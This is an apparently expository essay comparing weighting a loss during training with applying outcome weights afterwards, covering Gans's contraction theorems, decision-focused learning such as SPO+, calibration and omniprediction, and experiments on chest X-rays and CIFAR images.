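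A hospital that treats at a 1% threshold loses nothing directly if the model can't tell 20% from 60%. On the same scale, replacing Model A, which gives everyone a probability of 0.02, with Model B lowers the weighted loss by 0.0095 and the unweighted loss by 0.0138. Going from Model B to perfect diagnosis lowers the weighted loss by a further 0.0092 and the unweighted loss by a further 0.0352. The weights reduce the reward for both steps, but much less for the first, which lets the hospital send 800 patients home.

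So the curvature alone can't show that weighting harms this hospital. Weighting could harm it if learning to separate high-risk patients helps a network learn features that also matter near the threshold, or if the hospital later moves the threshold. The evidence for the stronger claim, that weighted training does worse even on the weighted loss, comes from the experiments with X-rays and photographs.

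### Why the scale matters

Multiplying both weights by the same number doesn't change the best output, but it changes every ratio in the table. With weights of 99 and 1, the reward for learning is higher than under ordinary log loss at every probability below 1. The last column uses the rule from Autor and colleagues' experiments, applied to a hospital where 2% of patients are ill. They scaled the weights so that a model reporting only the base rate would have the same loss with or without them. On that scale, the ratio drops below 1 once the probability rises above about 0.0026. A given rise in q reduces the ratio by the same proportion on all three scales.

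The scale of the loss wouldn't matter if engineers always offset a larger loss with a smaller learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step. Autor and colleagues expect engineers to do this, and conclude that larger weights can't make up for weaker incentives. But engineers also add penalties that keep a network simple. If the loss becomes 50 times larger and the penalty stays the same, the penalty has a fiftieth of its former influence, and the network can learn finer distinctions.

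Economists face a similar problem when they pay human forecasters. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers an expert who must predict tomorrow's flip of a biased coin and can practise with it today, at a fixed cost per flip. Every proper scoring rule leads the expert to report honestly, but some encourage more practice. Larger payments also encourage more practice, so a fair comparison must limit them. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) caps the payment and finds that the squared and log rules are each best in different settings.

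### Gans's general argument

Gans asks when leaving values out of training is best for every possible user. The theory describes a trained model by how spread out its beliefs are, where a belief is the calibrated probability that an output supports. Models A and B both have an average belief of 0.02, but B's beliefs are more spread out. Merging B's two groups produces A, but recovering B from A requires new information. When blurring one set of beliefs in this way produces another with the same average, the second is called a contraction of the first.

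In the theory, training selects the beliefs Q that minimise

E[H(Q)] + C(Q).

The first term falls as the beliefs spread out. The second term, C, is a cost of learning that stands for limited data, limited network size, penalties on complexity and early stopping. This approach follows *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022). No training program calculates C, and the theory doesn't explain how a particular network finds its patterns.

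The parameter t runs from 0, for an unweighted loss, to 1, for a loss with values fully embedded. The diminishing-value condition requires H to curve less at every probability as t increases, so more informative beliefs lose more of their value than less informative ones.

Theorem 1 states that, under this condition and some others, embedding values contracts the model's beliefs or leaves them unchanged. To see why, suppose the embedded loss led to more informative beliefs than the unweighted loss. The extra information would then reduce the embedded loss enough to justify the cost of learning it. It would reduce the unweighted loss even more, and the cost of learning is the same, so unweighted training would have selected it too. This contradicts the assumption that unweighted training led to less informative beliefs.

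According to Theorem 2, belief-first training is at least as good for every decision in which the user minimises expected loss. Someone with more informative beliefs can ignore a distinction and act as they would have with less informative ones. They may also do better by using the distinction, for example to treat one half of a group and send the other half home. The theorem doesn't assume a particular threshold, so it still applies if a hospital changes its policy after training.

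Gans gives an example that can be solved by hand. The Bayes risk is q − (1 − t)q², and the cost of learning is (λ/2)(E[Q²] − μ²)², where μ is the share of patients who are ill and λ sets how expensive learning is. Take μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, and write x for E[Q²], which grows as the beliefs spread out. Training then minimises

0.5 − (1 − t)x + 2(x − 0.25)².

The minimum is at x = 0.25 + (1 − t)/4. Gans chooses a solution that assigns some patients a belief of 0 and the rest a shared upper belief of x/μ. As t goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the upper belief falls from 1 to 0.75 to 0.5. The next table adds the expected loss per patient for two hospitals. One assigns a loss of 1 to each kind of mistake. The other assigns a loss of 4 to a false alarm and 1 to a missed case, so it treats a patient only when the belief is above 0.8.

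| Dial (t) | Beliefs and share of patients | Loss with equal costs | Loss when false alarms cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 for half, 1 for half | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 for a third, 0.75 for two thirds | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 for everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At t = 0.5, no belief reaches 0.8, so the second hospital never treats anyone and gets no benefit from the model. The first hospital still benefits. The example shows how the mechanism works, but not whether a real weighted loss flattens the arch, because the flattening is built into the formula for H.

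### Testing the assumptions

Gans answers that question for weighted log loss in Proposition 1. Its curvature relative to ordinary log loss, which has weights of 1 and 1, goes from w₁ at q = 0 to w₀ at q = 1. The diminishing-value condition therefore holds only if neither weight is above 1. Weights of 0.99 and 0.01, like those in *CheXNet*, meet this condition. If the weights are instead 99 and 1, the condition fails and the argument reverses, so weighting can make a model more informative.

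The condition can also hold for reasons unrelated to values. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 treat both mistakes alike, but they meet the condition because they halve the loss while the cost of learning stays the same. Weights of 0.99 and 0.01 don't meet it when compared with that halved loss, because the ratio in the first table rises above 1 for low probabilities. Theorem 1 then can't rank the two designs, so it supports belief-first training for this hospital only if the weights also make the loss smaller overall, relative to the cost of learning.

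Scale also affects the choice between unweighted losses. Log loss is at least twice as curved as squared loss at every probability, so Gans ranks it as more informative. But multiplying squared loss by ten makes it more curved than log loss at middle probabilities, and the ranking no longer holds.

Another assumption is that, for any two settings of the dial, one solution is a contraction of the other. Gans calls this a substantive restriction. It would hold if training had a single control, such as the amount of data, that made a model more or less informative overall. It can fail if one model separates the low-risk patients well and another separates the high-risk ones well.

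The worked example has solutions besides the ones Gans picks. At t = 0.4, Gans's solution has beliefs of 0 and 0.8. At t = 0.51, another solution gives half the patients a belief of 0.15 and half a belief of 0.85. Suppose a hospital loses 82 from a false alarm and 18 from a missed case, so it treats a patient only when the model's belief is above 0.82. With the first model, it never treats and loses an average of 9 per patient. With the second, it treats half the patients and loses an average of 7.5. The second model, which has more embedding, is better for this hospital even though the arch is flatter.

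Theorems 1 and 2 also assume that there are only two outcomes. Gans proves a similar result for three or more, but comparability is then a much stronger assumption because there are many more ways for two models to know different things. Gans considers comparability implausible for a language model that writes whole passages, and uses different mathematics for training on human feedback. Autor and colleagues expect weighting to do more damage as the number of classes grows. They report that Caplin and colleagues found only a small effect in a pneumonia task with two classes, which is the kind of task for which the theory is most secure.

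To check for contraction, engineers can calibrate the weighted and unweighted models on fresh patients. For each cutoff k, they then calculate the average amount by which each model's probabilities exceed k, counting the excess as zero for probabilities below k. If weighting has contracted the beliefs, the weighted model's average will be no higher than the unweighted model's at any cutoff. If it is higher at some cutoffs and lower at others, Gans accepts that the theory doesn't describe that case.

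### When people can't use the probabilities

Theorem 2 assumes that users apply the right threshold without effort. Gans doubts this, citing an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received calibrated probabilities from an AI system. Many overrode its confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments. Radiologists working with the AI did so badly that the researchers recommended giving many cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

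Theorem 3 adds a cost of attention, proportional to how much information the model's output carries about the patient. A doctor can pay the cost and use the output, or ignore the model. If the doctor would use either model, the embedded one is better when

attention price × information saved > value lost through worse decisions.

In the worked example with equal losses, the model at t = 0 tells the doctor exactly who is ill. That is one bit of information per patient, as much as the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. The embedded model, at t = 0.5, conveys 0.46 bits, and its mistakes produce a loss of 0.17 per patient. It saves the doctor 0.54 bits of attention, so it becomes the better model when each bit of attention adds more than about 0.31 to the doctor's loss. Above 0.5 per bit, the doctor ignores the fully informative model, because guessing produces a loss of only 0.5. The embedded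 model remains worth using up to about 0.73 per bit.

This measure of effort fits the doctor's problem poorly. The model at t = 0 gives a plain yes or no, which is easier to act on than a probability of 0.75, yet by this measure it is more than twice as demanding. A busy doctor who sees 0.02 on a screen may struggle because the number looks small, even though it is above the correct threshold of 0.01. In Theorem 3, embedding helps by discarding information, not by doing the threshold calculation for the doctor.

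The theorem also assumes that nobody can reformat the output. If reformatting is possible, Gans points out, a designer could train an unweighted model and show its results as a few risk categories or a recommendation. For example, the hospital's software could compare each probability with 0.01 and display "treat". This would spare the doctor the calculation without changing what the model learns, so Theorem 3 supports embedding only where such an interface is unavailable.

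### Replies and rival explanations

Few researchers have replied to either paper. The economics database IDEAS lists only Gans's paper as citing Autor and colleagues, and Gans extends their argument. Other work bears on their argument indirectly. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) found no consistent gain from adding the cost of each example to training on real datasets. This result counts against the aligned learning premise, but it doesn't show that weights cause harm.

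Autor and colleagues consider a rival explanation from statistics. Under standard conditions, giving some observations extra weight makes an estimate less precise. A heavily weighted model depends on a small number of ill patients, so accidental features of their X-rays can distort what it learns, however strong its incentive to learn. Autor and colleagues object that, if this fully explained the results, unweighted models should perform better even before their outputs are converted to allow for the costs, but the unweighted models don't. The objection is weak, because unconverted outputs are the wrong numbers for a weighted loss, however precise. The experiments may therefore show a real disadvantage of weighting without showing that weaker incentives cause it.

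A later paper, Bryan and Gans's *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (2026), complicates the case for belief-first training. It studies predictions that people combine with their own checks and other sources, and concludes that maximising a model's standalone accuracy is generally not the best aim. Suppose a doctor can already recognise severe pneumonia by listening to a patient's chest. A model that is good at spotting severe cases adds little, while a less accurate one that detects faint early signs could prevent more missed cases. Theorem 2 doesn't rule this out, because, as Gans notes, when users have other information the unweighted model must be more informative for each thing they might already know, and being more informative overall may not be enough.

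Both theories also assume that a model can get closer to the truth by using more resources, but some limits on learning are more like fixed bounds. A misspecified model can't match the truth exactly, so it must be wrong somewhere, and the loss determines where the errors fall as well as how much the model learns.

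## When a limited model does better by training on the decision

The strongest argument for including stakes in the training loss is that if a model has to be wrong somewhere, its developers would like it to be wrong where mistakes do little harm. A small network in a car can't learn every difference between street scenes. If its loss measures only accuracy, it will learn the differences that most improve its predictions on average, and these may not be the ones that determine whether the car should brake. If its loss measures the consequences of mistakes, the same network can use its limited capacity for distinctions that change decisions. Planner-aware losses for self-driving cars are based on this reasoning.

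### Three situations and two groups

Suppose a car meets three situations equally often. In situation A, the road is clear and nobody steps out. In B, parked vans hide the pavement, and somebody steps out 10% of the time. In C, a pedestrian is standing at the kerb and steps out 90% of the time. Braking when nobody steps out has a loss of 1, and failing to brake when somebody does has a loss of 49, so the car should brake when the probability that somebody will step out is at least 1/(1 + 49) = 0.02. It should brake in B and C but not in A.

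The model can form only two groups, so it must give two of the situations the same probability. The table compares its two main options with a larger model that can tell all three situations apart. The losses and costs are averages per case.

| Groups | Reported probabilities | Log loss | Squared loss | Cost if a miss costs 49 | Cost if a miss costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} and {C} | 0.05 and 0.9 | 0.241 | 0.062 | 0.667 | 0.067 |
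| {A} and {B, C} | 0 and 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| {A}, {B} and {C} | 0, 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.217 | 0.060 | 0.333 | 0.067 |

The remaining pair of groups, {A, C} and {B}, is at least as bad as {A, B} and {C} on every measure.

Log loss and squared loss are both lower when the model groups A with B, because 0 and 0.1 are close while 0.1 and 0.9 are far apart. But the braking threshold of 0.02 falls between A and B, so a model that reports 0.05 for both makes the car brake in every situation. The car brakes for nothing every time in A, 90% of the time in B and 10% of the time in C, and the average loss from its decisions is (1 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.667. If the model groups B with C, the car drives on in A without loss, and the average falls to (0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.333, which even the larger model can't improve on.

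Checking calibration wouldn't reveal the difference. A hazard appears in 5% of the A and B cases combined and in 50% of the B and C cases combined, so both two-group models are perfectly calibrated. Gans's theorem in favour of belief-first training doesn't apply, since neither model's beliefs are a blurred version of the other's.

The advantage reverses if the losses change. Suppose the developer later reuses the model to decide when to sound a chime, and both mistakes have a loss of 1. The threshold is now 0.5, and the model that can't tell B from C has an average loss of 0.333 per case, five times that of the model that can't tell A from B. In general, grouping B with C is better for thresholds below 0.1, and grouping A with B is better for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9.

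Outcome weighting doesn't reliably find the better pair. With weights of 49 to 1, the log losses for the three situations add up to 4.74 for {A, B} and {C} and 4.90 for {A} and {B, C}, so training still selects the first pair, which has twice the expected decision loss. Separating 0.1 from 0.9 still lowers the weighted log loss, although the car should brake in both cases. Training selects {A} and {B, C} only when the weights reach about 61 to 1, although that pair leads to better decisions once a miss is more than 9 times as bad as needless braking. Threshold weighting does better if enough of the weight lies below 0.1, and the model still reports calibrated probabilities.

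### Training through the decision

Researchers who study routing, stock control and similar problems call the belief-first design estimate-then-optimise. In the alternative, integrated training, they work out which actions each setting of the model would have led to in past cases, and keep the setting whose actions would have had the lowest decision loss. The trained system still predicts before it acts, but the decision loss has shaped its predictions.

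A popular method of integrated training comes from Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*. They write c for the true costs of the options, ĉ for the predicted costs and w for a decision, so c·w is the true cost of decision w. Let w\*(ĉ) be the decision that looks best under the prediction, and let z\*(c) be the lowest true cost that any permitted decision could achieve. The decision loss, which they call the SPO loss, is

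c·w\*(ĉ) − z\*(c).

This loss is hard to train on. A driver's best route usually stays the same when a predicted travel time changes by a second, so the loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the points where the route changes. Where the loss is flat, it gives no direction for adjusting the network. Elmachtoub and Grigas replace the SPO loss with an upper bound called SPO+, which is convex, or bowl-shaped, in the predicted costs.

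They first rewrite the loss without changing its value. Any decision w that looks best under ĉ has a predicted cost ĉ·w equal to z\*(ĉ), so they can subtract a multiple α of one and add the same multiple of the other:

SPO loss = max {c·w − αĉ·w} + αz\*(ĉ) − z\*(c).

Here w ranges over the decisions that look best. If several tie, the maximum picks out the one with the highest true cost. Three changes then turn this expression into SPO+:

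1. They let w range over all permitted decisions, which can only raise the maximum. For problems such as routing, the bound is still exact if α is large enough, because decisions that look bad under ĉ then receive a heavy penalty.
2. They fix α at 2, which can loosen the bound but leaves one formula for every case.
3. They replace z\*(ĉ), the predicted cost of the decision that looks best, with ĉ·w\*(c), the predicted cost of the decision that really was best. This can't be lower, so the result is still an upper bound, and it is now convex.

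The result is

SPO+ loss = max {(c − 2ĉ)·w} + 2ĉ·w\*(c) − z\*(c).

In the first section's example, the driver's fixed route costs 1 and the varying route turns out to cost 1.5. If the model knows the fixed cost and predicts v for the varying one, the formula reduces to the larger of 2.5 − 2v and zero.

| Predicted cost of the varying route (v) | Decision loss | SPO+ loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
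| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |

A prediction of 1.1 leads to the right route, but only just, and SPO+ still pushes it up to 1.25. SPO+ doesn't penalize the large error in a prediction of 3, because that error doesn't affect the choice.

Elmachtoub and Grigas fitted straight lines to the costs of two roads in 20 past cases. As with the driver, least squares put the switch between roads in the wrong place. Lines trained on the SPO loss looked nothing like the data but picked the right road every time. In larger shortest-path experiments, integrated training helped more as the linear model described the costs less accurately. A linear model trained on SPO+ beat a random forest, which is a much more flexible model.

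Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising the SPO+ loss also minimises the decision loss if the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) adds bounds on how much decision loss can remain when the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum. Elmachtoub and Grigas's proof assumes that the model can represent any pattern, so it doesn't cover the misspecified models that integrated training is supposed to help.

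The symmetry condition also matters. In situation B, let d be the predicted cost of driving on minus the predicted cost of braking. The SPO+ loss is max(0, 49 − 2d) when somebody steps out and max(0, 1 + 2d) when nobody does. With a 10% hazard, the average loss is lowest at d = −0.5, so the car drives on at an average cost of 4.9, whereas braking would cost 0.9. A larger model would make the same mistake. Both losses change at the same rate with d, so the more common outcome determines the decision, however costly the other one is. Least squares on the same data would predict the average difference, 50 × 0.1 − 1 = 4, and the car would brake.

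### How wrong the model has to be

*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches by regret, the expected loss from a decision minus the expected loss from the best possible one. It divides regret into parts according to how fast each shrinks as the number of observations, n, grows.

One part of the error never shrinks with more data, because the model can't represent the truth. Integrated training does at least as well on this part, since it selects the setting with the lowest decision loss, while estimate-then-optimise selects the one that best fits the data.

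Another part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and integrated training avoids it altogether. If expected decision loss is plotted as a curve against the model's setting, integrated training moves toward the bottom of the curve, where a small error in the setting hardly changes the loss. The best-fitting setting of a misspecified model usually lies on a slope, where the loss changes in proportion to the error. With 10,000 observations, errors in the setting are on the order of 1/100. They change the loss by roughly 1/100 on the slope, but only by about 1/10,000 at the bottom. An error on the slope can lower the loss as well as raise it, so its main effect is to make the result less predictable.

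Elmachtoub and colleagues call these two advantages a "double benefit". But estimate-then-optimise can do better on the part of regret that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the model family contains the truth, the best-fitting setting also has the lowest decision cost, so the first two parts vanish for both methods. Estimate-then-optimise then has lower regret because its estimates vary less from one sample to another. It can also produce fewer very large regrets when the model is slightly wrong.

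Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, judge whether a model is too wrong by comparing the size of its flaw with the sampling noise, which is of the order of 1/√n for n data points. They also consider sample average approximation, which uses no probability model and chooses the decision that would have performed best on past data.

Their experiments use a shop that orders several products, losing 5 on each unit left over and 1 on each unit it is short. In the model, demand for every product follows a bell curve, and one unknown number sets all the averages. Estimate-then-optimise picks the number that best fits past demand. Integrated training picks the number whose orders would have lost the least on that demand. Sample average approximation sets each order directly from past demand, without using the bell curves.

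| Model's flaw compared with sampling noise | Methods from lowest to highest regret |
|---|---|
| Much smaller | Estimate-then-optimise, integrated training, sample average approximation |
| About the same | No general order; integrated training was lowest in the experiments |
| Much larger | Sample average approximation, integrated training, estimate-then-optimise |

Estimate-then-optimise gives decisions that vary least between samples but are furthest off on average. Sample average approximation does the reverse, and integrated training falls in between on both.

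More data shrinks the noise but not a fixed flaw in the model, so it moves the problem down the table. A flaw of about 1% is comparable to the noise with 10,000 observations and ten times the noise with a million. At the bottom of the table, the best policy is to drop the probability model. That works for a shop placing one standing order, but Lan and colleagues note that it may not suit decisions that depend on circumstances, such as whether to brake.

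How well estimate-then-optimise works also depends on the kind of flaw in the model. In an example from Lan and colleagues, demand is slightly lopsided, so no bell curve fits it exactly, but the method still gives almost unbiased decisions. This is because a small amount of this lopsidedness has nearly the same effect as shifting the whole curve sideways, which the model can represent.

These analyses assume that expected cost varies smoothly with the model's settings, which is more realistic for stock levels than for a choice between two routes. For choices like routes, *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (Tan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result by Hu and colleagues (2022), that estimating first can reduce regret faster if the model family contains the truth and near-ties between options are rare.

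### Better decisions from worse predictions

Tan and colleagues tested a version of integrated training on transport and investment problems. In every setting they report, it had the lowest decision loss or close to it, though its prediction error was often higher than that of the other methods. It helped most when samples were small, decisions had many parts or the model was badly misspecified.

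Tan and colleagues also hedge the decision. A haulier with two routes would split the trucks evenly when the predicted costs are equal, shift them gradually as the difference grows, and send them all one way only when it is large. A small prediction error then moves a few trucks instead of the whole fleet. The researchers trained the model through this hedged decision and compared it with one whose decisions were hedged only after training, so hedging alone can't explain the results.

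But better decisions don't require worse predictions. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) derives the gradient of the decision loss, the direction in which training adjusts the predictions, from the gradient of squared error by filtering out the parts of the error that can't affect the decision. If a driver must take one of two routes, a forecast that is ten minutes too high for both doesn't change which one looks faster, so training on the decision doesn't correct that error. A model with spare capacity could correct such errors as well as those that affect the decision.

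Liu proves that the decision loss can't exceed the prediction error multiplied by the largest distance between two permitted decisions, so accurate predictions guarantee good decisions. Good decisions can still come from inaccurate predictions. Doubling every predicted travel time, for example, leaves the decisions and the decision loss unchanged, so someone who reads a travel time from a model trained only on its decisions can't assume that it's in minutes.

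A poorly designed decision loss can even give a perfect score to a model that has learned nothing. In *Pessimistic bilevel optimization approach for decision-focused learning*, Jiménez, Pagnoncelli and Yaman (2025) describe a model that predicts a cost of zero for every option, so that all the options tie. If the loss breaks ties in the model's favour, the model gets credit for the best choice every time. Counting the worst of the tied options prevents this but makes the loss much harder to minimise. Jiménez and colleagues developed an algorithm to minimise it and tested the algorithm on knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable items that fit within a limit. On the larger problems, it consistently made better choices than linear regression or SPO+.

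### What calibration guarantees to decision-makers

Developers who don't know the user's losses in advance can look for one predictor that is good enough for a whole class of decisions. Calibration gives them part of what they need. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) describe two guarantees that hold whatever the user's losses are. "No surprises" means that the user's average loss matches what the predictions led the user to expect. "No regrets" means that no other way of turning the reported probabilities into actions would have led to a lower average loss.

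Real predictors are only roughly calibrated. The paper measures their miscalibration by the calibration decision loss, which is the largest reduction in loss that any user could get by adjusting the probabilities before acting on them, with losses on a common scale. No finite amount of data is enough to estimate this quantity if users may make any adjustment, but estimation becomes feasible if the adjustments must keep the predictions in the same order.

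Pool adjacent violators, a standard recalibration method, makes an adjustment of this kind. It sorts cases by predicted probability and merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with the higher prediction has the lower observed rate. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, for every proper loss, this single correction does almost as well as the best order-preserving adjustment for that loss. Users who weigh errors differently can therefore share one recalibrated model.

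The car example shows the limit of these guarantees. Both two-group models have a calibration decision loss of zero. When A and B share a group, the car could not have used the probabilities better, but another calibrated model of the same size would have halved the loss from its decisions.

### One predictor for a class of losses

Omniprediction closes this gap by requiring the predictor to do almost as well on each loss as the best of a class of rival decision rules. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) allow only a simple conversion of its outputs into actions, essentially the one a user would apply to true probabilities. According to *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023), this conversion depends only on the prediction for the case at hand, so it takes much less computation than training a new model for each loss.

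*Omnipredictors* gives an example in which recalibration isn't enough. An event has probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are two measurements between 0.1 and 1. A user with a threshold of 0.5 should act when x₁ is greater than x₂, and a user with a threshold of 0.25 when x₁ is greater than x₂/3. These boundaries are lines at different angles, so a linear classifier trained for one gives the same score to some points on opposite sides of the other, and no adjustment to the score can separate them. A single omnipredictor can come close to the best result for both users.

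The method relies on multicalibration, a condition that computer scientists introduced to make predictions fair to different groups of people. A multicalibrated predictor is calibrated within many overlapping subgroups of cases as well as overall. *Omnipredictors* tests for this by checking that, among cases with the same prediction, no rival's output is more than slightly correlated with the outcome. If one is, it reflects a difference between cases that the predictor missed, and the algorithm uses it to refine the groups before testing again.

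*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) explains why this works by comparing the real world with an imaginary one in which events happen with exactly the predicted probabilities. Calibration ensures that acting on the predictions leads to the same average loss in both worlds, and the tests against the rivals ensure the same for each rival. In the imaginary world the predictions are the true probabilities, so no rival can do better than a user who acts on them. Since the losses match, no rival can do better in the real world either.

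For the car, suppose one rival brakes only in C and another brakes in B and C. A model that groups A with B predicts an average of (0.05 + 0.9)/2 = 0.475 over B and C, where the true rate is 0.5, so it fails the test for the rival that brakes in both. A model that groups B with C predicts 0.5 in C, where the true rate is 0.9, so it fails the test for the rival that brakes only in C. Only the model with three groups is calibrated and passes both tests. Its average loss is 0.333 when a miss has a loss of 49 and 0.067 when a miss has a loss of 1, which matches the better two-group model in each case.

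The strength of the guarantee depends on how good the rivals are. If the only rivals are treating every patient and treating none, ordinary calibration is enough, and a model that gives every patient a 2% chance of pneumonia qualifies. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues prove their result for convex losses that don't change too abruptly. They also show that multicalibration may not be enough for other losses, or for rivals made by applying cutoffs to the original ones.

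Omniprediction also requires a model that can represent more than any one of its rivals. *Omnipredictors* notes that even in natural cases such as the one with two measurements, no member of the rival class can be an omnipredictor. If the car can distinguish only two groups of situations, its developer must still choose which situations to merge, and to choose well needs to know how bad each kind of mistake would be.

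## Classification experiments: weighting during training or afterwards

Mathematically, either weighting during training or weighting afterwards can work better, depending on the scale of the weights, the limits of the model and the user's threshold. Autor and colleagues compared the two on real networks. They trained the same networks with and without outcome weights, then applied the weights to the outputs of those trained without them. They scored both on the weighted loss, which weighted training is designed to reduce. The networks trained without weights did better.

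### X-rays and photographs

The X-rays came from the public collection that Caplin and colleagues had used. Autor and colleagues kept the 91,324 images with a single label, which was one of fourteen chest conditions or "no finding", and held back 20% for testing. They trained a 121-layer network, already pretrained on ordinary photographs, for 40 epochs, or passes through the training X-rays. For the photograph experiments, they fine-tuned a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes.

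Most of the experiments gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. In the X-ray experiments, the heavily weighted class was pneumonia (0.3% of the training images), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart, 1.2%), pneumothorax (a collapsed lung, 2.4%), or infiltration (a cloudy patch in the lung, 10.5%). The photograph experiments used cats or maple trees, the hardest classes, because the network was already almost perfect on the others. Another X-ray experiment weighted every class by its rarity.

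The other method trained the network without weights, then multiplied each class's probability by that class's weight and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. If the network gives an X-ray a 2% chance of pneumonia, 18% of infiltration and 80% of no finding, the adjusted figures are 67%, 6% and 27%.

The table gives averages over five runs. Utility is a score for final decisions. Each image goes to the class with the highest output, and a correct answer receives that class's weight. Lower loss and higher utility are better.

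| Class with extra weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| All X-ray classes, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
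| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower average loss than weighted training in all seven experiments, for example 7% lower for pneumonia and 27% lower for cats. In six of them, even the worst run with weights applied afterwards had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training. The exception was infiltration, the most common of the four diseases, where the average loss was only 1.4% lower and the two methods' results overlapped.

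For pneumonia, Autor and colleagues also scored the unweighted network's outputs without adjusting them, and weighted training clearly beat these raw outputs. Most of its advantage comes from reporting 67% instead of 2% for an X-ray like the one above, and the same numbers are available without weighted training. An engineer who made only this comparison would miss that and conclude that weighting works.

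The adjusted comparison is fairer, but it doesn't prove that the weighted networks learned less. A network can also score worse because it is overconfident, in which case recalibration might close some of the gap. Testing this would require recalibrating both sets of outputs on fresh images and comparing them again.

The effect on decisions was much smaller than the effect on loss. It was zero to three decimal places for cardiomegaly and infiltration, and 0.001 for cats. Utility rose by 6% for pneumonia, but if pneumonia is as common in the test images as in the training images, that gain depends heavily on about 55 X-rays, each of which counts 99 times.

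Autor and colleagues also used the test images to pick the best epoch in each run, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic for both methods. For pneumonia, the adjusted outputs had the lower loss at every epoch of every run, so the choice of epoch can't explain which method did better. But the best epoch for loss was not always the best for utility, so a hospital using one network might not get both scores in a row of the table.

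The experiments also cover only one kind of value-embedded training, which gives each true class a fixed weight. The theory in the same paper allows a different penalty for every pair of true and predicted classes, so confusing two diseases with the same treatment could carry a very small penalty. The experiments did not test these pairwise penalties, nor did they test threshold weighting or decision loss, which have stronger theoretical support when a model is too limited to learn everything.

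### Earlier views

Engineers have weighted classes since at least the 1980s. In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos proposed MetaCost, which trains one model, uses its probabilities to relabel each training example with the decision that minimizes expected weighted error, and trains a second model on the new labels. It has to be run again whenever the weights on errors change. Elkan guessed in 2001 that using the weights in training would make little difference compared with using them in the decision. In 2022, Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded from experiments that whether the decision took account of the weights mattered more than the stage at which they were introduced. Autor and colleagues, who review this history, believe that they are the first to show that using weights in training can be counterproductive even when the results are scored with those weights.

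### Weights that wear off

In some networks the weights end up making almost no difference. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each and weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relationship. Each model's label was decided by a vote of nine networks, and on average 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Single networks that differed only in their random starting values agreed 78% of the time.

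Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it no longer has to trade one error against another, and it can keep lowering its log loss by making its outputs more extreme. In simple linear networks, the boundary between the classes then approaches the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, regardless of their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed a formal theory of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

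The outcome-weighting formula supports the same conclusion. A network that has memorised its training images in effect puts each image in its own group, where the probability is 0 or 1, so multiplying the odds by 99 changes nothing. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels at random, the weights still had little effect, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

Some of the effect of weighting survived with an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters. It didn't survive with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, although engineers often use the two methods for the same purpose. This is a problem for anyone who wants a weight to express a value judgment. If a hospital decides that a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the network may reflect that decision more or less strongly depending on a penalty that an engineer set for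 other reasons.

Engineers often stop training before the effect of weighting fades. They usually fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four epochs, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiments the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 to settle. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports similar experiments, in which weighting again had a strong early effect that faded. The pneumonia networks reached their best scores within ten epochs, so weighting was probably still affecting them.

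Early in training, weights can help a network learn rare classes faster. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, the common from the rare by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights that made up for the imbalance, it could make all these distinctions by about step 70.

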